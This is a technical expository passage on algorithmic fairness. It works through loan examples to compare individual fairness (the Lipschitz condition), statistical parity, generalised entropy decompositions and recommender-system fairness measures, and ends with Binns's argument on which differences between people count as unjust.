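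Dwork and colleagues worked out how large such a gap can become. Their answer uses the earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance that Zhou varied in the simulations. If each group's scores are a pile of earth of the same size, it is the smallest average distance that the earth has to travel to turn one pile into the other:

earth mover's distance = min Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y)

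Here h(x, y) is the share of group A that moves from x to y, and the minimum is over all plans that start with A's distribution and end with B's. For the twenty applicants, the distance is 0.20. Lowering every score in A by 0.20 achieves this minimum, and no plan can change the scores by less on average, because A's average has to fall by 0.20.

In this example the distance equals the difference between the averages, but groups with equal averages can also be far apart. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.50, and the other group is split evenly between 0.30 and 0.70. The earth mover's distance is 0.20. If the bank lends with a probability equal to the score, there is no gap between the groups. A stricter bank might subtract 0.50 from each score to get the probability, and reject anyone who scores 0.50 or less. That rule also meets the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, but it accepts 10%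 of the second group and nobody from the first.

Dwork and colleagues proved that, for any rule that meets the Lipschitz condition,

statistical parity gap ≤ L × earth mover's distance

(They state it for L = 1.) The proof pairs each member of A with a member of B, splitting people into fractions if necessary, so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That average is the earth mover's distance. The Lipschitz condition limits the difference in chances within each pair to L times the distance between the two people, so the average difference over all pairs is at most L times the earth mover's distance. Because the pairs include everybody exactly once, the average difference within pairs equals the difference between the groups' average chances.

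With L = 1, the gap among the twenty applicants can't exceed 20 percentage points under any rule. Lending to each applicant with a probability equal to their score produces a gap of exactly 20 points, because the two applicants in each of the ten pairs have scores that differ by 0.20.

The second half of the theorem generalises this. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some rule with L = 1 always produces a gap as large as the earth mover's distance. Dwork and colleagues prove this with linear programming duality. The smallest average distance the earth can be moved and the widest gap a fair rule can produce are answers to two forms of the same problem, so they are equal. The limit on distances matters because chances have to stay between 0 and 1. With L = 2, the bound for the twenty applicants is 40 points, but no rule can produce a gap wider than 34. With L = 20, the smallest value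 that allows the single threshold, the bound is 400 points, which is too large to rule out any gap.

The theorem describes the worst case, and a bank might choose another rule. Suppose it breaks even on applicants with a 60% chance of repaying and wants the most profitable rule with L = 1. It would then set each applicant's chance of acceptance to their score minus 0.35, or to zero if their score is below 0.35. This accepts 27.5% of A and 11% of B. The gap shrinks to 16.5 points, but B's acceptance rate falls to 40% of A's, from 68% when the chance of acceptance equals the score. The theorem limits the difference between the rates but not their ratio, and the 80% rule is based on the ratio.

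Individual and group fairness can both hold even when the groups' features are distributed very differently. A lottery that gives everyone a 40% chance satisfies both, which contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that the two are incompatible in this case. But when the distributions are far apart, an individually fair rule is no longer guaranteed to come close to parity.

Dwork and colleagues give an example with a much larger distance, in which an advertising network shows people one of two loan offers. The similarity measure sorts people into two clusters, roughly by credit score, with people in the same cluster very close together and the two clusters very far apart. A minority makes up 10% of the population. Nine-tenths of its members are in the low-score cluster, along with an equal number of people from the majority. If the network shows the better offer only to the high-score cluster,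 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority see it. With the clusters at distance 1, the earth mover's distance between the groups is 0.80, so the gap of 80 percentage points is the largest the theorem allows. An advertiser who wanted to avoid the minority could even replace the worse offer with a hostile message, which would drive away most of the minority but only a tenth of the majority, while everyone in a cluster would still get the same treatment.

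Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) show in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that both criteria are kinds of stability, but under different changes. Individual fairness means that predictions change little when a person's features change little. Statistical parity means that the overall acceptance rate stays the same when the mix of groups changes. If each applicant's chance of acceptance from the bank equals their score, and group B makes up a share π of the applicants, the overall acceptance rate is 0.625 − 0.20π. Raising someone's score by 0.01 then changes their chance by only one percentage point, but going from a pool entirely of A to one entirely of B lowers the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points.

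### Where the distance comes from

The simplest of several possible explanations for a distance of 0.20 between the groups' scores is a real difference in how likely people are to repay, perhaps because one group has lower incomes. This difference would remain even if the bank had perfect data, but it may still result from injustice. The thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "life bias" for cases in which groups with equal potential end up with different abilities because one was treated unfairly.

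Another possible source is poor measurement. Suppose the bank's records leave out rent payments, which would count in favour of many people in B, so every score in B is 0.15 too low. The true distance between the groups is only 0.05. If the bank still sets chances equal to the recorded scores, an applicant in A at 0.60 has a 60% chance of a loan, while an equally reliable applicant in B, recorded at 0.45, has a 45% chance. The rule meets the Lipschitz condition on the recorded distances but violates it on the true ones. Applying the condition to the recorded distances also prevents the bank from correcting the error, because two people recorded at 0.60 must get the same chance of a loan, even though the one in B has a 75% chance of repaying.

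Friedler and colleagues describe this as a difference between the "construct space", which holds the qualities that matter for a decision, and the "observed space", which holds the recorded data. If the distances between people are nearly the same in both spaces, a rule that is individually fair on the records is also fair on the true qualities. They use the term "structural bias" for measurement that distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. The rent example is an extreme case, since it leaves all distances within B unchanged. Their example is the SAT, an American college admissions test. Research found that its verbal questions work differently for African American students, which casts doubt on whether the scores measure those students' ability well.

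A third source of the gap is discrimination in the recorded outcomes. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers two groups that reoffend equally often, but police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. Suppose 40% of each group reoffend, and police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 30% and 20%. A model that predicts the records perfectly will give the groups average risks 10 percentage points apart, so the earth mover's distance between their predicted risks is at least 0.10.

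This kind of error is harder to detect than the missing rent payments. A bank that lends to some people at every score would eventually notice that borrowers from B recorded at 0.45 repay 60% of the time, but a court that checks its risk scores against arrest records would find nothing wrong, because the same bias affects both.

When the similarity measure is based on recorded scores, the Lipschitz condition allows a gap of 20 points between the groups whether the 0.20 difference in scores reflects income, missing data or biased records. Which recorded differences should count is a separate dispute.

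### Changing the similarity measure

Someone who thinks the recorded distance between the groups is too large can change the similarity measure. Dwork and colleagues suggest adjusting it until the earth mover's distance between the groups is small, so that individual fairness also produces parity. They link this to one rationale for affirmative action, that unequal access to resources leaves some people's potential undeveloped. On that view, the strongest people in the disadvantaged group are most similar to the strongest in the other group, even if their records differ.

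For the twenty applicants, one simple adjustment is to add a fixed amount to every score in B before computing distances. The table shows the effect with L = 1.

| Amount added to B's scores | Earth mover's distance | Largest possible parity gap | Largest permitted difference between an A and a B applicant who both scored 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 20 points | 0 points |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 points | 10 points |
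| 0.20 | 0 | 0 points | 20 points |

Adding 0.20 puts each applicant in A at distance zero from their counterpart in B, so any rule that meets the Lipschitz condition must satisfy statistical parity exactly. However, the bank is now allowed to treat two people with equal recorded scores differently.

The earth mover's distance uses only the distances between members of different groups, which are the hardest to determine. Dwork and colleagues think that existing machine learning techniques could help build a measure within each group, but that comparisons across groups may need human insight and knowledge of the field. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) similarly calls learning the measure from observed data an ill-posed problem without further context.

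The choice of distance formula affects measured individual fairness more in some tasks than in others. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) tested several formulas on a system trained for good performance and statistical parity. The choice made little difference in a hiring task, but in fraud detection the Bray-Curtis distance gave a different result from the others.

Changing the data can also change the measure by accident. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* examines k-anonymity, a privacy technique that makes records coarser, or deletes them, until every remaining person shares their recorded features with at least k − 1 others. On the Adult census data, the average difference between neighbours' predictions fell almost to zero when k was 10 or more. At k = 100, however, the statistical parity gap between men and women rose from 38 points to almost 68,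 and the equal opportunity gap from 20 to nearly 80. Neighbours' predictions became more alike largely because the coarser records made the neighbours look more alike, so the paper warns against presenting this as a genuine gain in fairness. Its measure based on the Lipschitz condition gave mixed results.

### When individual fairness narrows the gap

When the groups are close, the theorem guarantees a small parity gap without requiring the rule to use group membership. If the earth mover's distance is 0.02, for example, every rule with L = 1 has a parity gap of at most 2 points. But groups can have overlapping score ranges without being close. The twenty applicants' scores overlap from 0.35 to 0.70 and include six pairs of identical scores, yet the groups are 0.20 apart.

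Individual fairness also helps when a gap comes from inconsistent treatment. Suppose the bank requires a score of 0.60 from applicants in A but 0.70 from those in B. It accepts six people from A and one from B, a gap of 50 points. Using A's threshold for both groups adds the applicant in B at 0.60 and cuts the gap to 40 points. Instead accepting each applicant with a probability equal to their score cuts it to 20. If the similarity measure ignores postcodes, individual fairness also prevents a lender from refusing applicants in a neighbourhood where many members of a minority live while accepting people with the same finances elsewhere.

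Benítez-Peña and colleagues likewise expect similarity constraints to reduce group gaps that arise mainly from local inconsistencies. They add that the constraints can help when the groups occupy well-separated regions of the feature space. This conflicts with Dwork and colleagues' theorem, because separation makes the earth mover's distance between the groups large, and the similarity condition then allows a large gap between them.

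### Re-ranking for individuals and scoring groups

*What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether making search rankings fairer to individuals also makes them fairer to groups. People at the top of a ranking get most of the attention, even if those below are almost as relevant. A single ranking often can't correct this, so the study adds up attention and relevance over many searches. It defines individual unfairness as the largest mismatch between attention and relevance for any one person, and group unfairness as the largest mismatch for any group after averaging over its members.

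The study proves that, for a certain class of mismatch measures, group unfairness can never exceed individual unfairness, because a group's average mismatch can't be larger than the mismatch of its worst-treated member. This guarantee is stronger than any available for the loans, but it concerns different criteria. Both of the study's measures compare attention with relevance, so a group with lower relevance scores is supposed to get less attention. A ranking could score perfectly on both measures and still leave a large gap in attention between groups.

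The theorem also gives only an upper limit on group unfairness, so group unfairness can rise even when individual unfairness falls. Suppose each of two groups has one member who gets 0.4 too much attention and one who gets 0.4 too little. Individual unfairness is 0.4, but group unfairness is zero because the errors cancel within each group. If a new ranking gives both members of one group 0.2 too much and both members of the other 0.2 too little, individual unfairness halves to 0.2 but group unfairness rises to 0.2.

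Balagopalan and colleagues re-ranked search results to minimise individual unfairness while limiting the loss in ranking quality. They used two synthetic hiring datasets of 200 people each, about 13,500 Wikipedia articles grouped by region, and about 6,200 doctors grouped by sex. They measured mismatch in three ways: the difference in means, the differences in means and spreads, and the Wasserstein distance. The table shows the change in individual unfairness, then in group unfairness, when the re-ranking and the scoring used the same measure. Negative numbers are improvements.

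| Dataset | Means | Means and spreads | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, two relevance levels | −83%, −47% | −91%, −49% | −68%, −4% |
| Synthetic, continuous relevance | −62%, +36% | −62%, +75% | −41%, −58% |
| Wikipedia articles | −69%, −51% | −79%, −71% | −65%, +19% |
| Doctors | −70%, −62% | −87%, −61% | −64%, −8% |

Individual unfairness fell every time. Balagopalan and colleagues also scored each re-ranking on the other two measures, for a total of 36 group results. Group unfairness fell in 29 and rose in seven. Six of the seven increases were in the synthetic data with continuous relevance, where both groups have the same average relevance but it varies twice as much in one group. In the worst case, re-ranking by the Wasserstein distance raised group unfairness by 125% when scored on means and by 235% when scored on means and spreads. But when scored by the Wasserstein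 distance, group unfairness fell by 58% to 68% under all three re-rankings of the same data, so whether the groups gained depends on the measure.

The percentages may exaggerate the harm if group unfairness was small to begin with. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that the group results varied more than the individual ones. They suggest that many rankings may be equally good for the worst-treated individual but differ in how they treat groups. A method that optimises only for individuals does not favour the rankings that are better for groups. An older method, which minimises the total mismatch across all individuals instead of the largest individual mismatch, improved all three group measures by 32% to 42% on the synthetic data with continuous relevance. On the doctor data, however, it made two of the three worse, by 8% and 88%.

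## Splitting total unfairness into between-group and within-group parts

A comparison of group averages misses errors that cancel out within each group. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, proposed a single measure that counts both kinds of inequality and separates them. They borrowed it from economics, where it measures how unequally people share income, and replaced income with the benefit that each person gets from a prediction:

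benefit = prediction − true outcome + 1

A loan applicant who gets the right decision has a benefit of 1. One who gets a loan and defaults has a benefit of 2, and one who is denied a loan they would have repaid has a benefit of 0.

The measure is a generalised entropy index. It belongs to a family with a parameter, α, and a higher α makes the index more sensitive to inequality among people with large benefits. Speicher and colleagues used α = 2 in their experiments, which gives

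total = (1/2n) Σᵢ [ (bᵢ/μ)² − 1 ]

Here bᵢ is the benefit of person i, n is the number of people and μ is their average benefit. The index is zero if everyone has the same benefit. It also splits exactly into two parts:

between-group part = ½ Σ_g (n_g/n) [ (μ_g/μ)² − 1 ]

within-group part = Σ_g (n_g/n) (μ_g/μ)² × (index within group g)

The sums run over the groups, and n_g and μ_g are the size and average benefit of group g. The between-group part is what the index would be if everyone had their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

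Suppose each group has four applicants, and the bank changes its rule:

| | Benefits in A | Benefits in B | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| After | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The average benefit is 1 in both rows. Before the change, the squared benefits add up to 10, so the total index is (10 − 8)/16 = 0.125. The groups' average benefits are 1.25 and 0.75, and replacing each member's benefit with the group's average gives a between-group part of 0.031. After the change, the groups have equal averages, but the total index has doubled because the bank now makes four mistakes instead of two. When the two kinds of mistake are equally common, as here, the total index is half the error rate.

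The between-group part can be zero even when every mistake falls on one group. If the benefits are 1, 1, 1, 1 in A and 1, 1, 2, 0 in B, both mistakes are in B, but both groups average 1, so the total unfairness of 0.125 all counts as within-group.

Unlike ordinary gaps between group rates, the between-group part also depends on group sizes. In an example from Speicher and colleagues, two groups make up 70% and 30% of the people who would default, and the benefit is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If the false positive rate is 80% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, the between-group part is 0.06. Swapping the rates gives 0.04, although the gap is 20 points in both cases.

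### The twenty applicants

To apply the index to the twenty applicants, assume that each one stands for many people with the same score and, as before, that the scores are accurate.

| Rule | Average benefit in A | Average benefit in B | Between groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold of 0.60 | 0.975 | 0.775 | 0.0065 | 0.222 |
| Thresholds of 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B | 0.775 | 0.975 | 0.0065 | 0.235 |
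| Thresholds of 0.65 for A and 0.55 for B | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Chance of a loan equal to the score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.214 |
| Loans for everyone | 1.375 | 1.575 | 0.0023 | 0.057 |

A group's average benefit is 1 plus its acceptance rate minus its repayment rate. Group A's repayment rate is 20 percentage points higher than group B's, so their average benefits are equal only if the bank's acceptance rate for A is also 20 points higher. The thresholds that achieve statistical parity swap the two averages and leave the between-group part unchanged.

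Those thresholds also cut the equal opportunity gap, the difference in true positive rates between groups, from about 40 points to about 5, again without changing the between-group part. This is a problem for *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026), which reports only the within-group part of the index for its experiments because it says its comparisons of true positive rates already measure the same thing as the between-group part.

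### Equal benefits and similar treatment

Speicher and colleagues call the total "individual unfairness", and Pérez-Peralta and colleagues likewise present the index as a measure of both group and individual fairness. But the index does not measure whether similar people are treated similarly. It uses only predictions and true outcomes, without a similarity measure or any information from the application.

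Suppose two applicants from the same group both score 0.60 and get loans, but one repays and the other defaults. The bank treated them identically, but their benefits are 1 and 2, so the index counts them as unequal. Conversely, a lender who could foresee every default would have an index of zero, even if it gave opposite decisions to people with identical records, which would violate the Lipschitz condition for every L.

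Total unfairness and the Lipschitz condition are barely related in the example of the twenty applicants. Lending with a probability equal to the score meets the condition with L = 1, while the single threshold needs an L of at least 20, yet their total unfairness is similar, at 0.214 and 0.222. Thresholds of 0.65 and 0.55 violate the condition for every L but raise the total only to 0.225.

Speicher and colleagues had two objections to the Lipschitz condition. A model can satisfy it by giving everyone the same result, whatever they deserve, and a fair model still satisfies it when all its decisions are reversed. Their index penalises the reversal but is much less effective against uniform decisions, since lending to everyone has by far the lowest total in the table. In an example from their appendix, all applicants have identical records and 10% of them would repay. Refusing everyone is right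 90% of the time and gives an index of 0.056, while lending to everyone is right 10% of the time and gives 0.012. Because the index divides benefits by their average, the difference between 1 and 2 counts for less than the difference between 0 and 1, so undeserved loans raise the index less than undeserved refusals.

Ben-David and colleagues call similarity-based fairness "outcome-oblivious" because it ignores true outcomes, and they note that it doesn't identify which of two people the model mistreated. Equal benefits uses true outcomes and does identify who fared worse, since a benefit of 0 is worse than a benefit of 1. They also argue that a small set of people should be enough to prove a violation of individual fairness, whoever else is in the data. Two people with different benefits are enough to prove that benefits are unequal, but no small set can prove that the index exceeds 0.2,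 because adding enough correctly treated people would bring it below that level.

A result about one notion therefore needs a separate argument before it applies to the other. Xu and Strohmer's theorems about the Lipschitz condition don't imply that statistical parity raises the within-group part of the index. A rise in the within-group part also doesn't show that a model has begun to treat similar people differently, since the model may just be making more mistakes. The within-group part doesn't compare people across groups, although separate thresholds can give similar people in different groups different decisions. It can also rise without any reordering of people within a group. For example, thresholds of 0.65 and 0.55 raise it from 0.215 to 0.225 without changing the order.

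### The theorem and experiments of 2018

Both parts can fall together, so the exact split does not by itself imply a trade-off. Speicher and colleagues proved a narrower result about models that meet a given accuracy requirement. If the model with the lowest total does not also have the lowest between-group part, then the model that does must have a higher total. Its within-group part must therefore be higher by more than its between-group part is lower. This follows almost directly from the definitions. Few lenders start from the model with the lowest total, and a lender starting from an ordinary model might be able to reduce both parts.

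Their experiments used the Adult data (44,434 people after they removed small racial categories) and COMPAS (5,786 defendants). They trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a random forest, and averaged the results over ten random splits into training and test data. They ranked people by their predicted chance of a favourable outcome and varied the share who received an unfavourable prediction. As that share grew, accuracy rose and then fell, but the index kept rising.

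The three models' results on COMPAS also reflect the index's smaller penalty for favourable mistakes. The random forest was the least accurate, at 65%, but had the lowest index, at 0.134. The logistic regression had an accuracy of 66% and an index of 0.145, and the support vector machine had 67% and 0.151. More of the random forest's mistakes must have been in defendants' favour than the other models' for its index to be the lowest.

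The between-group part was a tiny fraction of the total. For the logistic regression on COMPAS, the total peaked at about 0.6 and the between-group part at only 0.01. The fraction grew when Speicher and colleagues divided people into more groups by combining sex, race and age. They proved that subdividing groups never reduces the between-group part, which equals the total if every person is a separate group. However, a small fraction is weak evidence that group differences are unimportant. For the twenty applicants under the single threshold, the between-group part is only 3% of the total, yet the bank accepts 60% of one group and 20% of the other.

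Speicher and colleagues also tested training that targets only group fairness, using a method by Zafar and colleagues to equalise false negative rates between white and non-white defendants in COMPAS. Because not reoffending is the favourable outcome, this amounts to closing the equal opportunity gap. They trained a series of logistic regressions, tightening the constraint in steps of 5% from no constraint to the strictest possible. As the between-group part fell, the within-group part for white defendants rose almost continuously. The total also rose as the constraint tightened from 80% to 60% of its original slack, and at some settings it exceeded the total for the unconstrained model. This confirms that the trade-off can occur in real data, but the evidence comes from one method on one dataset, and the total did not rise at every step.

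### Limiting the total during training

Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, took the opposite approach: they limited total unfairness and observed what happened to the groups. They used Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census and records of American law students, and trained on 70% of each dataset. They grouped people by race in COMPAS and by sex in the other datasets.

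For each dataset, Jin and colleagues trained a logistic regression and considered 201 thresholds for its scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005. An algorithm then searched for the random mixture of thresholds that made the fewest mistakes while keeping the index below a chosen limit. The algorithm works like a repeated game in which one player picks a threshold and the other sets the penalty for inequality. They ran each mixture 10,000 times on the test data.

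They also changed the benefits. In their group comparisons, a correct prediction was worth 8, a false positive 13 and a false negative 3, and α was 1. With these benefits and α = 2, total unfairness for the eight applicants before the bank's change is 0.049 instead of 0.125, although the between-group part is still a quarter of the total. Index values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same benefits and the same α. Jin and colleagues found that a larger base value makes the index easier to estimate reliably from a sample, but warn that too large a value makes the index so small that unfairness becomes hard to detect.

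Tighter limits lowered the index on the test data and raised the error rate, as intended. The effects on groups went in opposite directions in the two main datasets:

| As the limit on the total tightened | Adult, men and women | COMPAS, white and African American defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Between-group part | Rose | Fell |
| Gap in false negative rates | Widened | Narrowed |
| Gap in false positive rates | Widened | Narrowed |

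The between-group part was very small compared with the total in every dataset. Jin and colleagues concluded that limiting the index has no specific effect on equalised odds or equal opportunity. However, they proved that equalised odds makes the between-group part zero if the groups have the same rate of favourable outcomes.

Their design may partly explain the mixed results. Every rule in the mixture applies the same threshold to everyone, so the algorithm could lower the total only by choosing different thresholds or mixing them differently. Whether this narrows a gap depends on how many people in each group have scores near the thresholds. A method that could change the model or treat the groups separately might produce different results.

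### Recommendations for groups and for individual users

The largest of these comparisons, *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025), tested eight recommender systems on three datasets. Recommender systems suggest items such as films or jobs. Individual fairness again means equal benefits, with each user's benefit measured by the quality of their recommendations, and it involves no similarity measure.

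| Dataset | Items | Test users | Attributes that define groups | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M | Films | 620 | Sex, age, occupation | 12 |
| JobRec | Job titles | 523 | Degree, experience, field of study | 36 |
| LFM-1B | Music artists | 16,611 | Sex, age, continent | 29 |

The systems were four small open language models (GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B), each with two prompts. Both prompts contained the user's history, and one added the user's sensitive attributes. Each system recommended ten items per user. Rampisela and colleagues scored each list with NDCG, which runs from 0 (no relevant items) to 1 and is higher when relevant items appear near the top.

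They then computed ten measures of inequality between groups and three among individual users. The three individual measures, which also have group versions, are the standard deviation, the Gini index and the Atkinson index. The Gini index is 0 when everyone's score is equal and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The Atkinson index is closely related to generalised entropy. The table gives two of the measures for the system they examined most closely, GLM-4-9B without sensitive attributes.

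| Dataset | Standard deviation between groups | Standard deviation among users | Gini between groups | Gini among users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.055 | 0.330 | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| Job titles | 0.093 | 0.183 | 0.828 | 0.956 |
| Music artists | 0.149 | 0.380 | 0.162 | 0.462 |

For films, someone who looked only at the groups would think that the system served everyone about equally well, yet its quality varied enormously from user to user. The Atkinson index gives an even sharper contrast, with 0.015 between groups and 0.636 among users. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, explains that this index splits by multiplication:

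1 − total = (1 − between-group part) × (1 − within-group part)

The within-group part for films is therefore about 0.630, almost as large as the total.

The formula guarantees that the Atkinson index among users is at least as high as the index between groups, so only the size of the difference is a finding. Much of the inequality among users also comes from lists with nothing relevant in them. The system found a relevant film for only 37.7% of users, so 62.3% scored zero, and the Gini index cannot be lower than the share of people with zero. For job titles, even the most successful system found something relevant for just 6.5% of users, so a Gini index near 0.95 there reflects failure for almost all users more than favouritism towards some.

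Rampisela and colleagues also varied the number of groups by dividing users by one, two or three attributes. Inequality between groups generally grew with each added attribute. Inequality within groups stayed roughly constant, except for the standard deviation on job titles, which rose. Within-group inequality was always higher than inequality between groups and nearly as high as inequality among all users. But half of the 36 groups in the job data had seven members or fewer, and one had a single member, so chance had a large effect on their averages.

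Adding sensitive attributes to the prompt usually made little difference. The main exception was Ministral-8B on music, where average quality fell from 0.310 to 0.208 and the Gini index among users rose from 0.638 to 0.750.

### Agreement between the rankings

Someone choosing among the eight systems may care more about which one is fairest than about the scores. Rampisela and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau (τ), the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, and treated two rankings as equivalent if τ was at least 0.9. Without ties, equivalent rankings of eight systems can disagree on the order of at most one of the 28 pairs, because one disagreement gives a τ of 0.93 and two give 0.86.

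No individual measure consistently produced system rankings equivalent to those of any group measure. The closest group measure was the coefficient of variation between groups (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It always correlated strongly with an individual measure, with τ between 0.64 and 0.79, but never reached 0.9. The average quality for the worst-served quarter of groups couldn't rank the eight systems on job titles because it was zero for all of them.

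The next table gives τ for several pairs of measures, recalculated from the study's published scores. The values have one decimal because rounding in those scores creates some ties.

| Measure between groups | Measure among users | Films | Job titles | Music artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Standard deviation | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gini | Gini | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Atkinson | Atkinson | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
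| Coefficient of variation | Gini | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The same formula can produce very different rankings when applied to groups and to individuals. The choice of formula matters just as much, including for benchmarks that average ranks over several criteria. On films, GLM-4-9B without sensitive attributes had the smallest standard deviation between groups and the largest among users, so by this measure it was the fairest of the eight systems to groups and the least fair to individuals. It also had the best average quality, at 0.231. Llama-3.1-8B without sensitive attributes had the smallest standard deviation among users, but mainly because it served most of them badly, with an average quality of 0.140. The Gini and Atkinson indices avoid this problem because they measure differences relative to the average. On both indices, the system that was fairest to groups was also the fairest to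 individuals in all three datasets, though the rest of the ranking often differed.

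## Whether the conflict lies in the principles or in the measures

To accept equal shares of groups A and B while treating equal scores equally, the bank must hold a lottery, provided that a higher score never lowers an applicant's chance. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) argues that this conflict is between particular measures, and that group and individual criteria can express the same ideal of fairness. Many papers instead present it as a conflict between two ideals.

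Binns considers two principles that might lie behind the criteria. One is consistency, Aristotle's idea that judges should treat like cases alike. It resembles individual fairness, but it doesn't specify which cases are alike. Thresholds of 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B are consistent in one sense, since everyone with the same score and group gets the same decision. The two applicants at 0.60 count as alike only if the bank ignores their groups, and consistency alone gives it no reason to do so.

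The other principle is egalitarianism. One version, luck egalitarianism, holds that nobody should be worse off because of circumstances beyond their control. A similarity measure can express this principle, even though it sounds like group fairness. For example, if two college applicants have the same exam score but one took the exam in a second language, the college can count that applicant as better qualified.

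Binns therefore sees the real choice as one about which differences between people are unjust. Suppose one group of applicants has lower scores on the SAT, the American admissions test, and a college concludes that adversity lowers that group's scores by 100 points on average. The college could require statistical parity or treat a score of 1500 from that group as similar to 1600 from the other. If it concludes instead that the scores differ because the groups made different choices, it could compare the raw scores or require equal calibration, meaning that a given score is equally reliable in both groups.

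| Assumed source of the differences | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity of raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust circumstances | Similarity of scores adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

The familiar conflict is between raw similarity and statistical parity, which rest on opposite assumptions. Adjusted similarity and equal calibration conflict for the same reason, but in that case the individual criterion corrects for injustice. Two group criteria can also conflict, as in the dispute over COMPAS, where critics wanted equal false positive rates and defenders pointed to calibration. No imperfect model can provide both when the groups reoffend at different rates.

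Benítez-Peña and colleagues take the opposite view in their survey, where they describe the incompatibilities as reflecting "deeper normative tensions" about which dimensions of fairness should come first, and not just as technical artefacts. The table supports Binns on one point, that neither principle belongs to a single family of measures. But people who disagree about which row applies disagree about justice as well as facts, so the conflict of principle mostly remains in the choice of row.

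### Judging each case on its own

Some people prefer individual fairness because they think decisions should be about individuals, not groups. Binns connects this view with a separate legal idea, individual justice, which German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit* (justice in the particular case). Individual justice requires a judge or official to assess each person on their own circumstances, without relying on generalisations from earlier cases.

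An individually fair model still judges each person by generalising from others. For example, a bank might give an applicant a score of 0.60 because 60% of past borrowers with similar records repaid. If the applicant missed three payments while in hospital, but the records show only the missed payments, the model treats the applicant like everyone else who missed three. A better similarity measure could include hospital stays, but it would still sort people by a fixed list of features. Binns concludes that individual fairness is a kind of generalisation about groups, where each group consists of people the similarity measure treats as identical.

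Individual justice can even conflict with individual fairness. A loan officer who reads each applicant's explanation may discover something important that the model missed, but two officers may decide the same application differently. Valuing case-by-case judgement is therefore a reason to keep a human involved, or not to use a model at all, but no particular reason to prefer the Lipschitz condition to statistical parity.

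### Counting unequal schooling

In the earlier example, an applicant in A and an applicant in B both score 0.60. With thresholds of 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B, the bank refuses the first and accepts the second. Suppose that the score depends partly on education, that B's members went to worse-funded schools, and that the bank estimates the applicant in B would have scored 0.80 with the schooling A's members had. The bank decides to include this estimate in its similarity measure.

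| | Recorded scores | Scores adjusted for schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant in A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Applicant in B | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Distance between them | 0 | 0.20 |
| Smallest L that allows opposite decisions | None | 5 |

The conflict no longer exists for this pair. If the same adjustment applies to everyone in B, the two thresholds become a single one of 0.70 on the adjusted scores. The rule then meets the Lipschitz condition with L = 20, as the single threshold of 0.60 did on the recorded scores, and it also satisfies statistical parity. The original single threshold is now the unfair one, because it accepts the applicant in A at 0.60 and refuses the one in B at 0.40, even though their adjusted scores are the same.

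This works only because the adjustment equals the whole difference between the groups. Suppose the bank decides that schooling explains half of the difference, and adds 0.10 to the scores in B. An applicant in A at 0.60 now matches one in B at 0.50, but the thresholds that achieve parity reject the applicant in A and accept the one in B. Thresholds of 0.65 for A and 0.55 for B would treat such pairs equally, but they accept five people from A and three from B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Binns discusses the two extremes, where the differences are either mostly unjust or mostly a matter of choice. A view of justice between these extremes is coherent, but it fits neither statistical parity nor similarity in raw scores.

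The adjustment also assumes that everyone in B went to a worse school. If only eight of the ten people in B did, along with two of the ten in A, and the bank adds 0.20 to just those people's scores, the groups' average adjusted scores still differ by 0.08. Adjusting for each person's actual schooling is closer to the luck egalitarian principle than a bonus for group membership, but it leaves part of the gap. Agreement on the principle can help the bank choose its similarity measure and parity rule. Whether a useful decision rule can satisfy both is then a mathematical question, and the incompatibility theorems still apply.

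In the loan case, better schooling in the past would have raised the applicant's chance of repaying, but adjusting the score now does not, so the applicant in B still has a 60% chance. Binns's lending example combines two kinds of injustice that differ in this respect. Clerks had been more lenient with men who paid late, which distorts the records, so a correction would make the predictions more accurate. Women were also more often single parents with unpredictable expenses, which may actually affect repayment. Correcting for that is a form of compensation, and it leaves either the bank or the applicants it turns away worse off.

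### Who may decide

Binns acknowledges that institutions will find it hard to agree on how much of a difference is due to choice, and that outsiders can question both their answer and their right to decide. An organisation that can't justify its assumptions may have to stop using a model for the decision.

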